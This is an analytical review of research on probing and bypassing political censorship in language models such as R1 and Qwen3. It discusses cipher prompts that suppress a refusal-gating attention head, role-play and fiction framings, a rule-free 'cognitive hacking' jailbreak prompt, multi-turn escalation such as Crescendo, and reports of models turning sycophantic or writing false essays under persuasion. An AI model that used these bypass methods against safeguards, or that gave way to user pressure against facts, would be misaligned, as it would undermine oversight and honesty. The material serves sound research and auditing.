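Masking cut refusals by more than half in every model, so most refusals must have depended on what the original prompt asked for. If topic names alone had set them off, masking should have made little difference, at least where the masked prompt still contained the name.

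This doesn't show that the censorship is shallow, because the masked prompt is only "Can you answer questions about…" followed by the topics, which isn't a request for information about them. Testing whether the censorship depends on wording would require a masked prompt that requests the same information as the original.

The figures also don't measure Chinese censorship specifically. The prompts concern several countries, and a refusal to help with a request about France counts as much as one about China. GPT-4o, which isn't subject to Chinese rules, falls from 37.4% to 7.0%, much like Qwen 2.5, which falls from 38.7% to 4.8%.

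The study takes the low score of the R1-trained Llama as a sign of censorship, but the model has the lowest S of the seven only when partial refusals are left out. When they are counted, it has the fourth highest, and Mixtral has the lowest because it partly refused 24% of the masked prompts. The score for Llama 3.1 8B is the least reliable, since it is based on only 13% of the masked prompts, which may well differ from the ones on which the model broke down.

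### What a probe shows

All the evidence so far comes from models' replies. When a model answers a reworded question, researchers can't tell from the reply whether it recognised the subject, but they can look for signs of recognition in its internal calculations.

A model processes a prompt in layers, and each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Qwen3-8B. A linear probe is a simple classifier that works on this list. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the prompt into one of two groups according to whether the total is above or below a threshold. Frank trained probes on 24 politically sensitive prompts and 24 controls, using the formula

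w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here w is the set of weights. X is a table with a row of internal numbers for each of the 48 prompts, y is a column with 1 for each sensitive prompt and 0 for each control, and I is the identity matrix. The constant λ, which Frank set to 1, keeps the weights from becoming very large.

Frank's probes sorted every prompt correctly, at every layer he examined, in all nine models. This alone doesn't show that the models contain a special representation of political sensitivity, because the same kind of probe, trained on Qwen3-8B, also scored 100% at telling questions about food from questions about technology, science from history, and geography from music. When he shuffled the labels at random, so that the prompts within each group had nothing in common, the probes still scored 100% from the third layer onwards.

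However you divide three points on a sheet of paper into two groups, you can draw a straight line between the groups, as long as the points don't all lie on one line. The same holds in higher dimensions if there are enough dimensions for the number of points, and Frank had 48 points in 4,096 dimensions. A probe can separate any 24 of them from the others, so a perfect score on the prompts that trained it carries no information about politics.

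In a better test, Frank trained the probe on five subjects, such as Tibet, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, and tested it on a sixth, repeating this with each subject held out in turn. Probes trained on shuffled labels now scored about 50%, the same as guessing, while probes trained on the real labels scored between 91.7% and 100% at the best layer of each model. What the probe learned from some subjects, such as Tibet, must have carried over to others, such as Tiananmen, so it can't simply have memorised the name of each place.

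These figures are somewhat inflated because Frank chose the best layer after seeing the results. GLM-4 averages 78.8% over a band of middle and later layers that he had fixed beforehand, compared with 94.8% at its best layer in that comparison. Some of the held-out subjects also had as few as two test prompts.

The held-out test shows that the model represents something the sensitive subjects share, but that may be their connection to China rather than their sensitivity. The sensitive prompts concern China and the controls do not, so a probe that only detected "this is about China" would also carry over from Tibet to Tiananmen. To rule this out, the controls would need to include harmless Chinese subjects, such as cooking or high-speed trains.

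A model can recognize a political subject without censoring it. The probe for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini scored 97.9% on held-out subjects. A probe can also detect a political signal in Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, yet the model refused no political questions in English and only 6.2% in Chinese. Frank therefore divides the process into three stages: the model detects the subject, selects a type of reply through a learned step he calls routing, and writes the reply. Models learn detection almost automatically as they learn to read. He argues that censorship depends on the routing, and supports this by showing that removing the political signal from some models changes their replies.

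If this is right, "words or meaning?" is really two questions, because detection could depend on meaning while routing depended on something narrower.

### From recognition to refusal

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for the routing step, mainly in Qwen3-8B. Frank first measured how strongly each of 17 prompts activated the political signal at layer 16. Some of the prompts contained the same politically significant word in different settings. A prompt that used the word in connection with tourism scored 6.2, and an openly political one scored 8.2. The score depended on the rest of the sentence as well as on the word.

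But a high score didn't always lead to a refusal. A prompt that was political only by implication scored 8.19 and got a factual answer, while an explicitly political one scored 7.76 and got a refusal. If the model refused every prompt above a certain score, it would have refused the first one too. The results fit the idea that Qwen3-8B can recognise a political question without its usual wording but refuses only the explicit kind. This rests on two prompts from a set that Frank calls exploratory, so the idea still needs a larger test.

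He then looked for the parts of the model that turn recognition into refusal. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 attention heads, small components that pass information from one position in the text to another. Frank ran pairs of matched prompts, such as one asking what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and one asking the same about the Berlin Wall, and swapped a single head's activity between the two. If a head helps to cause refusal, using its activity from the Berlin prompt should make the model treat the Tiananmen prompt more like the Berlin one, and the reverse swap should make the model treat the Berlin prompt as more sensitive.

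One head at layer 17 did best on both counts. It concentrates on the politically relevant word in sensitive prompts and on punctuation in the controls. It comes just after the layers where the political signal forms, so the model's representation of that word already includes information from the rest of the sentence. Frank calls this head the gate. Heads at layers 22 and 23, which he calls amplifiers, strengthen the signal towards refusal. When he switched off the gate in Qwen3-8B, five of the six amplifiers he tracked weakened by between 5% and 26%.

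Swapping the gate's activity closed only about 1% of the gap between the sensitive prompts and their controls. This small effect is unlikely to be due to chance, since none of 10,000 random reshufflings of the data produced a combined score as high. But Frank tested only ten of the 1,152 heads this way, and others may matter as much.

Switching off the gate also barely changes what a model writes. Phi-4-mini refused 33 of 33 prompts normally and 32 of 33 without the gate, as judged by people. Frank had to interfere with 26 heads to bring this down to 14. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, interfering with a whole group of heads reduced refusals only from 30 in 30 to 29. The gate may start a chain of events that leads to refusal, but other things clearly can too. Single heads also had less influence in the larger models he tried, such as the 9-billion-weight version of Gemma, so there is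 no reason to expect one decisive gate in a model the size of R1.

In the same paper, Frank asked Qwen3-8B eight questions in English on each of 15 subjects. The model refused all eight about Tiananmen, one about Falun Gong (a religious movement banned in China), and none about the other 13 subjects. Three AI judges classified half of its answers on Tibet as steered and half as factual, and all eight on Hong Kong as factual.

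If the model reacted to politically sensitive meaning in general, it would have refused questions on far more subjects. It also doesn't refuse every sensitive name, since the questions named Tibet and Xinjiang as openly as Tiananmen. The refusals could come from a policy about Tiananmen as a subject or from a habit tied to the name. The eight Tiananmen questions can't separate these explanations because they all use the name. Separating them would take eight questions that describe the event without naming it.

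### A test with a cipher

Frank's last experiment keeps the meaning of the prompts but removes the familiar words. He wrote the prompts in a simple letter cipher and explained the cipher within each one, so the model could work out the content. He tested Qwen3-8B on political questions, and Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B on requests that models refuse on safety grounds, with 120 pairs of prompts for each model.

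The models treated the encoded message as a puzzle and began to decode it instead of refusing. In all three, the signal that normally precedes a refusal fell sharply, and the gate in Phi-4-mini lost 78% of its contribution. The signal partly recovered at later layers. Frank suggests the model may have begun to work out the content too late for the gate to respond, although he notes the recovery could also reflect decoding itself.

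This is weaker evidence about political censorship than it seems, because a model that starts on a puzzle has not told the user anything about 1989, so the result doesn't count towards a bypass rate. There was also little censorship to remove. By an automatic count, Qwen3-8B refused only nine of the 120 questions in plain text and none in cipher. Two people also read the plain-text replies, and one marked 22 as refusals while the other marked 44, so the number of plain-text refusals is uncertain.

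To check whether the gate was responsible, Frank recorded its activity on the plain text and inserted it while the model processed the cipher. In Phi-4-mini this brought back refusals for 58 of 120 prompts, up from none with the cipher alone. Frank again relied only on an automatic count of refusals, but an effect this large is good evidence that the cipher worked in that model by keeping the gate from responding. In Qwen3-8B, the only one of the three models that Frank tested on political questions, the same procedure brought back no refusals, whether he restored one head or ten.

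## What happens when the question is put as a story, a hypothetical or a role?

A tester can leave the sensitive name undisguised and ask for a reply that the model doesn't have to assert as its own view. The author of a story doesn't vouch for what happens in it. In a hypothetical, the model accepts a premise for the sake of argument. In a role, it speaks as someone else. If post-training has only taught the model to avoid certain statements in its own voice, any of these framings might get past the censorship. A model that has learned to avoid the subject itself should censor its replies under all three.

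A filter that searches for a name ignores the framing, so these tests are easiest to interpret on a downloaded model.

### What each framing changes

The Great Molasses Flood is a harmless subject for trying out story, hypothetical and role-play prompts. In January 1919 a storage tank burst in Boston, and a wave of molasses killed 21 people. The company that owned the tank blamed an anarchist bomb, but after years of hearings a court-appointed auditor found that the tank had been too weak.

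For the fiction version, a tester might ask for a short story about a firefighter on duty that day. The model can make up the firefighter and his street without misleading anyone. But the reply is harder to use, because a reader can't tell from the story alone which details the model learned and which it invented.

A hypothetical might ask who should have paid the victims, supposing the company knew that the tank leaked. The model can discuss this without agreeing that the company knew. But the question contains the claim, so the answer shows whether the model will discuss it, not whether the model already knew it. To get facts from a hypothetical, the tester has to suppose something else, for example that a museum is planning a room on the flood, and ask which events the room should show.

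To use a role, the tester might ask the model to speak as the company's lawyer. It would probably blame the anarchists, which would fit the role but be false. That answer would not show what the model would say if asked directly. Nor would a frank account of 1989 from a model playing a dissident, even though the account may be true.

The framings often overlap, as in a novel with a first-person narrator, which combines a story with a role. Testers can also have a model continue a text attributed to an "unbiased AI", although this mainly tests what the model knows.

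Some evidence suggests that it matters who is responsible for the words. Naseh and colleagues found that R1 would translate censored articles, and a translator isn't responsible for what the original says. But R1 was also given the articles, so it didn't need to supply any facts. To write a story about the same events, it would have to supply the facts and be responsible for the words.

Liu and colleagues used invented towns in their prompts, but the user still asks for a plan that would work in real life. Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, offered a practical framework for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but pointed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese. Liu and colleagues didn't try a fiction test, which would keep the Chinese cities and ask for a novel in which a character organises the petition.

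### Few success rates

Webster lists requests for a novel or other fiction as a common way around R1's censorship, but again gives no success rate. He adds that the technique tends to work on smaller or weaker models. Since R1 is not a small or weak model, he may have been drawing on general experience with such attacks. In the one role-play example he describes, he combined the role with encoded text, control characters and a required output format. R1 complied, but any of these could have been the reason.

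Liu and colleagues' automated search also used roles. Its tools included persona framing, indirection and obfuscation, which it combined and adapted in up to 64 attempts per request. The search succeeded with most of the refused requests, though even a weak method can succeed fairly often in 64 attempts. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the successful prompt used a role, or how often a role alone would have worked.

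The Oversight Board, the body Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, also used creative formats in a study. According to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, the board put seven questions to ten commercial models, asking for things like critical pamphlets and limericks about both restrictive and permissive governments. Comparing the two kinds of government helps control for the subject, but with seven questions it is hard to separate the effect of asking for a limerick from that of the particular request.

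Published rates for these framings are scarce. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* appears to be the only study that gives figures for the same political prompts with and without such a framing, and its framing is unusual.

### A dilemma that often raised refusals

The researchers call their method "cognitive hacking" and describe it as tricking the model into a hypothetical scenario without constraints. In practice, they put a short passage before each political prompt, telling the model that it is an AI without rules and that kittens will live or die depending on whether it obeys. This combines a role with an emotional threat, but they don't ask the model to accept a political premise or set the political question within a story.

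Like the susceptibility score, the refusal rates in the table leave out failed replies. The other columns give full answers as a share of all replies, including failed ones.

| Model | Refused, plain prompt (%) | Refused, with dilemma (%) | Change (points) | Full answers, plain prompt (%) | Full answers, with dilemma (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7 | 65.7 | +27 | 42.4 | 5.2 |
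| GPT-4o (unreliable figures) | 37.4 | 62.7 | +25 | 51.8 | 5.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5 | 29.7 | +9 | 59.1 | 32.1 |
| Llama 70B trained on R1's output | 25.8 | 27.4 | +1.5 | 51.9 | 47.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5 | 21.8 | −11 | 58.2 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 7B | 21.0 | 6.9 | −14 | 62.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1 | 29.7 | −33 | 34.0 | 7.5 |

The row for GPT-4o contains an error. Its shares of partial refusals (29.13%) and full answers (5.17%) match Qwen's to two decimal places, and its four categories add up to 91.86% instead of 100%. The refusal rate of 62.7% comes from dividing GPT-4o's complete refusals, 57.56%, by this incomplete total. If the 57.56% is correct and no replies failed, GPT-4o's refusals rose by 20 points, not 25. Its true share of full answers is unknown.

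Three models refused less often with the dilemma, but most of that drop did not turn into full answers. Llama 3.3 70B is the only model in the table that gave more full answers with the dilemma, and the gain was less than 4 points. About two thirds of its drop in refusals became partial refusals. OLMo also refused less, but it gave fewer full answers because its partial refusals rose from 9.3% to 20.7% and its failed replies from 9.0% to 16.4%.

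Llama 3.1 8B shows the largest fall in refusals, but 88% of its replies to the dilemma prompts were failures, compared with none on the plain prompts. Its refusal rate of 29.7% is based on the other 12%. It failed almost as often on the masked prompts, which contained no role or threat, so the failures may be a technical fault rather than a response to the dilemma.

The change for the Llama model trained on R1's output is too small to interpret. GPT-4o classified all the replies, including its own. On OLMo's replies, its labels matched the majority label of three AI judges only 86% of the time, even though it was one of the three.

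Qwen's result is the clearest, but it has at least two possible explanations. Qwen may have followed a political policy that the prompt failed to override. Or the passage in the prompt may itself have caused refusals. The researchers copied it word for word from a paper published in 2024, and prompts that declare a model free of all rules are a well-known kind of jailbreak (an attempt to get round a model's safeguards), which developers train models to refuse.

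The study doesn't report a control that would help to decide between them, such as asking Qwen to describe the molasses flood after it reads about the kittens. If Qwen also refused that request, the rise would have little to do with politics. The study's prompts also often ask for more than facts. One asks for a plan for American protesters to regroup if the authorities detain their leaders, and another asks for evidence that the Turkish president lied to Western Muslims.

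The result shows that reframing a question can make a model refuse more. It doesn't refute Webster's claim about novels, because he tested a different model and a gentler framing. A single bypass rate for "role-play" would mean little, since a plain request to write as a historian and a command to abandon all rules may have opposite effects.

### Is the dissident only an imitation?

The main objection to role-play tests is that a model playing a dissident may just be reproducing what dissidents usually say. Its reply would then not show what information the model has learned or how it would answer outside the role.

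Roles can also move models a long way in the other direction. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) gave four models neutral descriptions of 14 events involving the United States and China, each with an American and a Chinese interpretation. The models had to choose one, or say that both were right or both wrong. The researchers ran each event three times, for 42 choices per model. Without a role, the models chose the Chinese interpretation 14% to 24% of the time. When the prompt told them that they were Chinese patriots and should answer from the Chinese perspective, they chose it 93% to 100% of the time.

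The Chinese model, Qwen 2.5 72B, went from 21% to 93%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini from 19% to 95%. It would be implausible to conclude that the role revealed support for Beijing that censorship had kept hidden in GPT-4o-mini. By the same reasoning, a dissident role that brings out criticism of Beijing doesn't show that the model had been suppressing that criticism.

The patriot prompt was strong because it specified both the models' role and the perspective to take. The models also needed no knowledge to answer, because the prompt included both interpretations. In contrast, adding a request to be unbiased, without any role, didn't change the share of any answer by more than 10 points.

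Another part of the experiment suggests that models check statements less carefully when playing a role. The researchers labelled each interpretation with its country and then swapped the labels, so that the American view appeared as China's and vice versa. Without a role, Qwen called both interpretations wrong in 67% of cases and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in 76%. With the patriot role, these figures fell to 21% and 31%. The models may have been rejecting the mismatch, or the labels may just have confused them.

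Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, measured the effect of roles on a much larger scale. They gave seven open models descriptions of 200,000 invented people, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach. In each role, the models completed the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements with four levels of agreement. The test scores respondents from −10 to 10 on two axes, economic (left to right) and social (libertarian to authoritarian).

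Even without political labels, the roles spread the models' positions widely, across 14% of the possible political space for Qwen2.5-7B and 49% for Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers then added "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to every description and measured the average change in position. In the table, positive numbers mean a move to the right or towards authoritarianism.

| Model | "Right-authoritarian": economic | "Right-authoritarian": social | "Left-libertarian": economic | "Left-libertarian": social |
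|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +1.4 | +2.7 | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Zephyr-7B | +1.8 | +1.8 | +1.1 | −1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.6 | +1.4 | +2.8 | −0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.5 | +3.7 | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +4.7 | +7.2 | −1.0 | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +5.2 | +6.9 | −0.9 | −1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +5.6 | +6.9 | −1.8 | −2.4 |

Two words in a role description moved the three largest models by about 5 points on the economic axis and 7 on the social one. Rewording the instructions without changing the roles moved the models' average positions by only 0.3 to 1.6 points, so the phrasing of the instructions can't explain the large shifts, though it could explain some of the small ones.

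The left-libertarian label had less effect, probably in part because the models' answers were already mostly left-libertarian. It also moved three of the small models to the right on economics. Qwen2.5-7B moved further right with the "left" label than with the "right" one, which shows that a model can fail to imitate the role it is given.

Milder roles can also shift a model's answers. Role descriptions with a historical theme tended to produce answers to the left of the model's average, while those about business produced answers to the right. Asking a model to discuss 1989 as a historian may therefore shift its politics, even if the user only wants a neutral and knowledgeable speaker.

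The study by Bernardelle and colleagues is clearly limited as evidence about censorship because they worked in English, forced the models to choose from fixed answers and didn't test censored subjects. The questionnaire also asks for opinions, which a model can adjust to suit a role much more easily than facts, because the model doesn't need to know anything about an event.

Suppose a character in a story about the flood mentions that the company painted the tank brown to hide its leaks. This is true, and if neither the prompt nor the character's description mentioned it, the model must have learned it in training. The imitation objection is therefore strong against conclusions about a model's opinions but fairly weak against conclusions about its knowledge, as long as the reply contains specific facts that the tester didn't supply. Even then, a model that knows a fact may not be willing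 to state it when asked directly.

### How to tell knowledge from performance

A tester can start by building checkable facts into the request. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), a grader scores replies about sensitive Chinese topics for factual accuracy and gives a refusal 50, presumably leaving lower scores for replies that contain falsehoods. This kind of scale suits fiction well, because a vivid but invented account should score lower than no answer.

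One of that study's sample questions asks about the Tank Man, who stood in front of a column of tanks in Beijing the day after the killings. No one has reliably established his identity. A story that describes the scene correctly shows some knowledge, but if a character confidently reveals his real name, the model has made it up. The grader has to accept invented private details, such as a street vendor who watches the tanks, as a normal part of fiction, but mark invented public facts, such as a death toll, as errors.

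The tester could also ask for an author's note that separates history from invention. This makes grading easier but changes the test, because the author has to vouch for the note. If the story describes the events frankly and the note gives the official account, the censorship probably depends on whether the model is making a claim in its own voice.

Asking for accounts from opposing roles helps to separate facts the model has learned from details it adds to fit a role. For the flood, the tester would ask for one account from the company's lawyer and another from the lawyer for the victims' families. They should disagree about the bomb, but if both say that the tank burst in January and killed 21 people, those details probably don't come from the role. For 1989, the roles might be a protester and a government spokesman. A fact that the spokesman concedes is better evidence of what the model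 has learned than one that only the protester mentions. The spokesman's silence about a fact is weak evidence that the model hasn't learned it, because leaving things out is part of his role.

The tester can't get the model's own view by averaging the two accounts. Bernardelle and colleagues found that opposite labels don't produce equal and opposite shifts, and on economics they sometimes move a model in the same direction.

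A role can change a model's accuracy on any subject, and Bernardelle and colleagues cite earlier work in which roles reduced it. A tester who uses an eyewitness role for Beijing should therefore use the same role for Derry as a matched control.

Finally, the tester should ask the direct question again outside the role, preferably in a new conversation so the model can't copy from its own story. If the model gives the facts as a character but refuses or recites a template answer when asked plainly, it has the information and the censorship depends on the framing. If it repeats the official account in both settings, the cause could be either a firm policy or distorted knowledge.

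No published test of political censorship appears to combine a story or role with all of these checks, although each check needs only a few extra prompts.

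## What changes when the questions build up over a conversation?

A story or role-play prompt fits in one message, but many chatbot conversations run longer. In 2024, more than 65% of American users said they regularly had multi-turn conversations with language models, according to figures that Ablove and colleagues cite. Testers can use a conversation to approach a censored subject gradually, a method called multi-turn escalation. They start with background that the model will discuss freely, then build each question on the last answer. A conversation about 1989 might begin with China's economic reforms, move on to what students disliked about them, and reach the army several questions later. By then the question doesn't need to name the place or date, because the conversation already contains them.

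The model's weights don't change during a conversation, so it learns nothing lasting from it. Before each reply, the model processes the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies, as one long prompt. If its answers change, the cause must be the earlier text, the wording of the new question, or chance.

In 2024, Microsoft researchers introduced an automated version called Crescendo, in which software writes each question in response to the last reply. Webster ran Crescendo and a similar method from Meta against R1, using prompts that R1 had censored. He reports that these conversations quickly got a full response by making the question more general. But the answer to a more general question may leave out the censored fact. He again gives no success rate.

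### Eight questions in Korean

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, published a more detailed example in which one of its researchers asked R1 eight questions in Korean on 25 January 2025. The first two were direct. Asked whether China's system could collapse and become democratic, R1 listed pressures such as a growing middle class but concluded that democratisation was impossible. Asked whether Xi Jinping was an authoritarian dictator, R1 acknowledged authoritarian policies, then wrote that the Chinese people supported him.

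The researcher then asked what problems the suppression of Hong Kong's democracy movement had caused. R1 replied that the crackdown had undermined "one country, two systems", the principle under which Beijing had promised Hong Kong autonomy. Asked next how likely a Chinese invasion of Taiwan was, it answered that an invasion was unlikely and that victory would be costly and uncertain. Asked again about the government's collapse, it now answered that regime change was possible in the long run. It listed the Communist Party's problems, including corruption and the concentration of power, but added that the Party was dealing with them.

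The seventh question, on the suppression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, got the longest reply. It described camps, mass surveillance, forced labour and separated families, and used the word "racism". Finally, the researcher asked R1 to explain Xi's dictatorial behaviour. Its answer included constitutional amendments that extended his rule, the political use of anti-corruption campaigns and strict social controls.

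The post concludes that R1 is easier to manipulate than other AI systems and that it isn't simply a propaganda tool. The conversation supports the second conclusion much better than the first. The word "dictatorial" came from the researcher, but R1 supplied the constitutional amendments and the details about Xinjiang. R1 therefore had information that contradicts the official account, and it gave that information in at least one setting.

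It is much less clear that the escalation led R1 to give the information. The researcher never asked about Hong Kong, Taiwan or Xinjiang in a new conversation, so R1 might have answered just as frankly without the earlier questions. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) reports that the January version of R1 gave complete answers to 30% of a set of sensitive questions in Chinese, without any build-up. The May 2025 update did so for only 2%, so the same conversation might go differently with a later version.

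The questions about Xi can't be used to measure the change either, because their wording changed. The second question asked whether he was a dictator, while the last one assumed he was. Even then, R1 wrote only that his leadership was "often viewed" that way. The two questions about collapse make a better comparison, and the change between their answers was modest. R1 stressed the government's strong control and public support both times, and added only that collapse was possible in the long run. The second version also asked whether the government might collapse "like past Chinese governments", which encourages a yes because all of those governments collapsed.

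The use of Korean also complicates the result, because R1's censorship varies with the language. Even the first replies were partly frank, although the questions openly named Xi, the Party and Xinjiang. A habit triggered by names or a policy about subjects should have produced censored replies throughout. The censorship may have been weak in Korean from the start, leaving little for the escalation to overcome. Results in one language can't be assumed to hold in another. *Guided Intelligence*, by Colville, Yang and colleagues, found that several Chinese models were easier to trick into giving dangerous information in English than in Chinese.

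It was also a single conversation. Each reply becomes part of the prompt for the next, so a chance difference early on can affect everything after it. The eight replies are closer to one observation than eight, so a tester would have to repeat the whole conversation many times to learn how often it ends the same way.

### Follow-up questions that got nowhere

Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested DeepSeek's V3, Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen in Simplified Chinese, using more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. One topic was a July 2025 scandal in which hundreds of children got lead poisoning from food containing industrial pigments. DeepSeek replied that the government was already investigating and that its priority was to protect people's lives. When the testers asked for more detail and the names of those responsible, its replies were just as vague.

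This is the only series of follow-up questions that the organisation describes, so the 100 prompts don't amount to 100 failed attempts. V3 also first came out in December 2024, seven months before the scandal, so it had no information to withhold unless DeepSeek had since updated the model or the app had searched the web.

The testers also started with the sensitive question and kept asking for more, rather than building up to it, while the Korean conversation went through several other subjects before it returned to Xi. A vague official reply may make the next one more likely to be vague, since the model processes both as one text. But R1's first two replies in Korean also leaned towards the official account, and it still gave franker ones later.

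The two tests also had different results for language. Reporters Without Borders got almost the same results in English, French and Japanese as in Chinese, and concluded that changing the language doesn't help. It tested different models with different questions, at least six months later, and any of these differences could explain why Korean seemed to matter in January.

### Long conversations in an app

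If an app's input filter reads only the newest message, a short question that relies on earlier turns can pass because it contains no sensitive name. The output filter can still delete the reply. This apparently happened when Reporters Without Borders asked DeepSeek to list Chinese Nobel laureates and the name of the dissident Liu Xiaobo began to appear.

A deletion like this can also affect later answers. The model can build on the deleted reply only if the service hides it from the user but keeps it in the record that it passes back to the model, and the user can't see whether it does. The service may also add a system prompt or web search results, so the tester doesn't know the full text that the model is responding to.

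Ablove and colleagues avoided these complications by opening a new chat for every question, so their results don't cover filters in long conversations.

With a downloaded model, the tester controls the whole conversation history and can write the earlier turns in advance, so that only the last question varies between runs. In an app, the model's replies differ from run to run, and so does the rest of the conversation.

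### Why might the replies change?

A franker reply late in a conversation may contain information that the model had all along. The questions may have led the model to the subject in steps each too small to trigger censorship. If so, the reply should contain accurate details that the tester didn't supply, as the reply on Xinjiang did.

The model may instead be agreeing with the user. Language models tend to adapt their answers to what a user seems to believe, which is known as sycophancy. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, a 2025 study, found that they often do this more when given context from their interactions with the user. This may have happened in the Korean test, because the researcher describes the method as "guiding the model toward agreeing with my perspective". Sycophancy could explain the word "dictatorial", but not the specific facts.

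Persistent users can also get models to write things that are plainly false. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues, 2026), one model played a user who spent five turns pressing another for an essay against the scientific consensus, such as one arguing that the Earth is flat. Of 540 conversations, 155 (29%) produced at least one such essay. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them most often, including in all 30 of its conversations about creationism, although it would surely have described evolution correctly if asked. An essay written on request isn't quite a statement of fact, and the simulated user could ask for it in a fictional character's voice. Still, as with role-play, a changed reply doesn't necessarily show what the model knows.

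The remaining possibility is that earlier text of any kind weakens the censorship. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, a 2025 paper, gives a useful way to write down the change:

p(y | x, ∅) → p(y | x, c)

p(y | x, ∅) is the probability that the model gives reply y to question x at the start of a conversation, and p(y | x, c) is the probability after it has processed earlier text c. The paper calls this a shift in belief, but the definition covers only what the model writes or does, so it fits disclosure and agreement equally well. The paper's distinction between text meant to change the model's position and text that merely accumulates, for example while the model does research, is more useful here. If ordinary text has the same effect as a careful escalation, the order of the questions isn't what causes the shift.

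*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* provides the best evidence on this question. The researchers placed unrelated questions and answers before each sensitive question. In most tests, these were general-knowledge questions that the model had itself answered correctly. This made Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model, considerably more truthful about censored subjects, although the earlier exchanges had nothing to do with China. Its accuracy also rose notably when the earlier exchanges were random chat. The researchers suggest that models may "forget their censorship training" in conversations with many turns.

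But the effect didn't keep growing with more text. With general-knowledge examples, it was strongest at 16 and weaker at 32. If earlier text simply weakened the training, 32 examples should have worked at least as well as 16, so a decline would suggest that something else is involved. The exact peak is uncertain because the researchers chose such settings using only ten questions.

The reasoning traces of the May 2025 version of R1 often include a remark that the user has been asking a wide range of factual questions, so R1 may be treating the sensitive question as the next item in a quiz. That can't be the whole explanation for Qwen3, since random chat helped too. Either way, the Korean conversation might have become franker if the first seven questions had been about cooking.

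### Three control conversations

To separate these explanations, a tester needs conversations that match the escalation in length and language but don't build up to the sensitive question. In one, the tester asks neutral questions, then the same sensitive question that ends the escalation. Without this comparison, the tester can't tell whether the model is responding to the sequence of questions or just to the presence of earlier text.

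Testers have to run the neutral conversation separately on each model, because some models become more responsive after a single exchange, whatever the subject. In a forum task over four turns, *Toward Agentic Governance* (2026) found that the share of replies in which Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B engaged with the discussion rose from 72.5% to 99.8%, almost all of it by the second turn. Engagement stayed flat for Claude and fell for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

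As another control, the tester could build up to a false claim that the same user might want to hear, such as that Xi commanded troops in Beijing in 1989, when he was a local official in Fujian province. A model that is only revealing information it already has should reject the claim, while one that is following the user may accept it.

In the last control, the user steers the model towards the official position. This only works if the model's first answer is frank, because otherwise it has little room to move in that direction. R1's reply on Hong Kong would have been a suitable starting point. If a user who praises stability and national unity can turn that reply into the official account just as easily, the direction of the change reflects the user's views.

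| What changes the replies | Neutral conversation, then the sensitive question | Escalation towards a false claim | Escalation towards the official position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual questions draw out what the model knows | Still censored | Model rejects the claim | Model keeps to the facts |
| Model agrees with the user | Still censored | Model accepts the claim | Model adopts the official account |
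| Any earlier text weakens the censorship | Franker | Model rejects the claim | Model keeps to the facts |

More than one of these can be true of the same model. Casademunt and colleagues, who ran the experiment with unrelated exchanges, have evidence that the last row applies to Qwen3, but Qwen3 could also be sycophantic.

No audit published in 2026 appears to use these controls to study political censorship, or even to report bypass rates by turn. The automated search by Liu and colleagues worked on individual requests, not multi-turn conversations.

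Researchers who automate an audit would also have to choose the model that asks the questions carefully. Some of the refusals that Nogueira and colleagues recorded on Holocaust denial came from the model playing the user, which wouldn't argue for denial. A censored model in that role might likewise avoid the political questions it was supposed to ask, which would make the model under test look more resistant than it is.

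A conversation gives the model several chances to produce an uncensored reply. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a model that answers a direct question 10% of the time, five attempts give a 41% chance. A bypass rate that counts success at any point in a five-turn conversation should therefore be compared with the chance of at least one success in five separate attempts at the direct question, rather than with the success rate of a single attempt.

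## Does the model know what it will not say?

An indirect prompt can only bring out information that the model retained from training. If the reply is accurate, the model had the information and something had suppressed it under direct questioning. A model without the information can still write a fluent but inaccurate reply full of names and dates, and a test that only counts refusals records both replies as successes.

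The answer also helps distinguish the two deep forms of censorship, which are a policy of withholding answers and knowledge distorted by the training text. Here, a model knows a fact if it can state it correctly without being given it in the prompt, and does so too often for luck to be a good explanation.

Occasionally a model states facts in its reasoning trace and then leaves them out of its final answer. Naseh and colleagues got 13 refusals from the downloaded version of Alibaba's QwQ-32B and printed one of them, a reply to a request to summarise what happened in Tiananmen Square. The reasoning trace covered the mourning for the reformist leader Hu Yaobang, the declaration of martial law, the crackdown of 3–4 June and the dispute over the number of dead. The model then wrote that it couldn't discuss such a sensitive subject, and its final answer contained none of these facts.

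Few replies reveal this much about what the model knows. R1's censored replies have empty reasoning traces, and a steered answer gives no sign that the model could have given a better one. Testers therefore need a list of facts to check replies against.

### Ninety questions and 1,500 facts

The fullest test is *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, which Casademunt and colleagues published in March 2026. Earlier researchers had mostly tried to extract hidden information from models that they themselves had trained to lie or keep a secret. Such artificial habits may be unusually easy to detect, so the team used censored Chinese models as a naturally occurring case.

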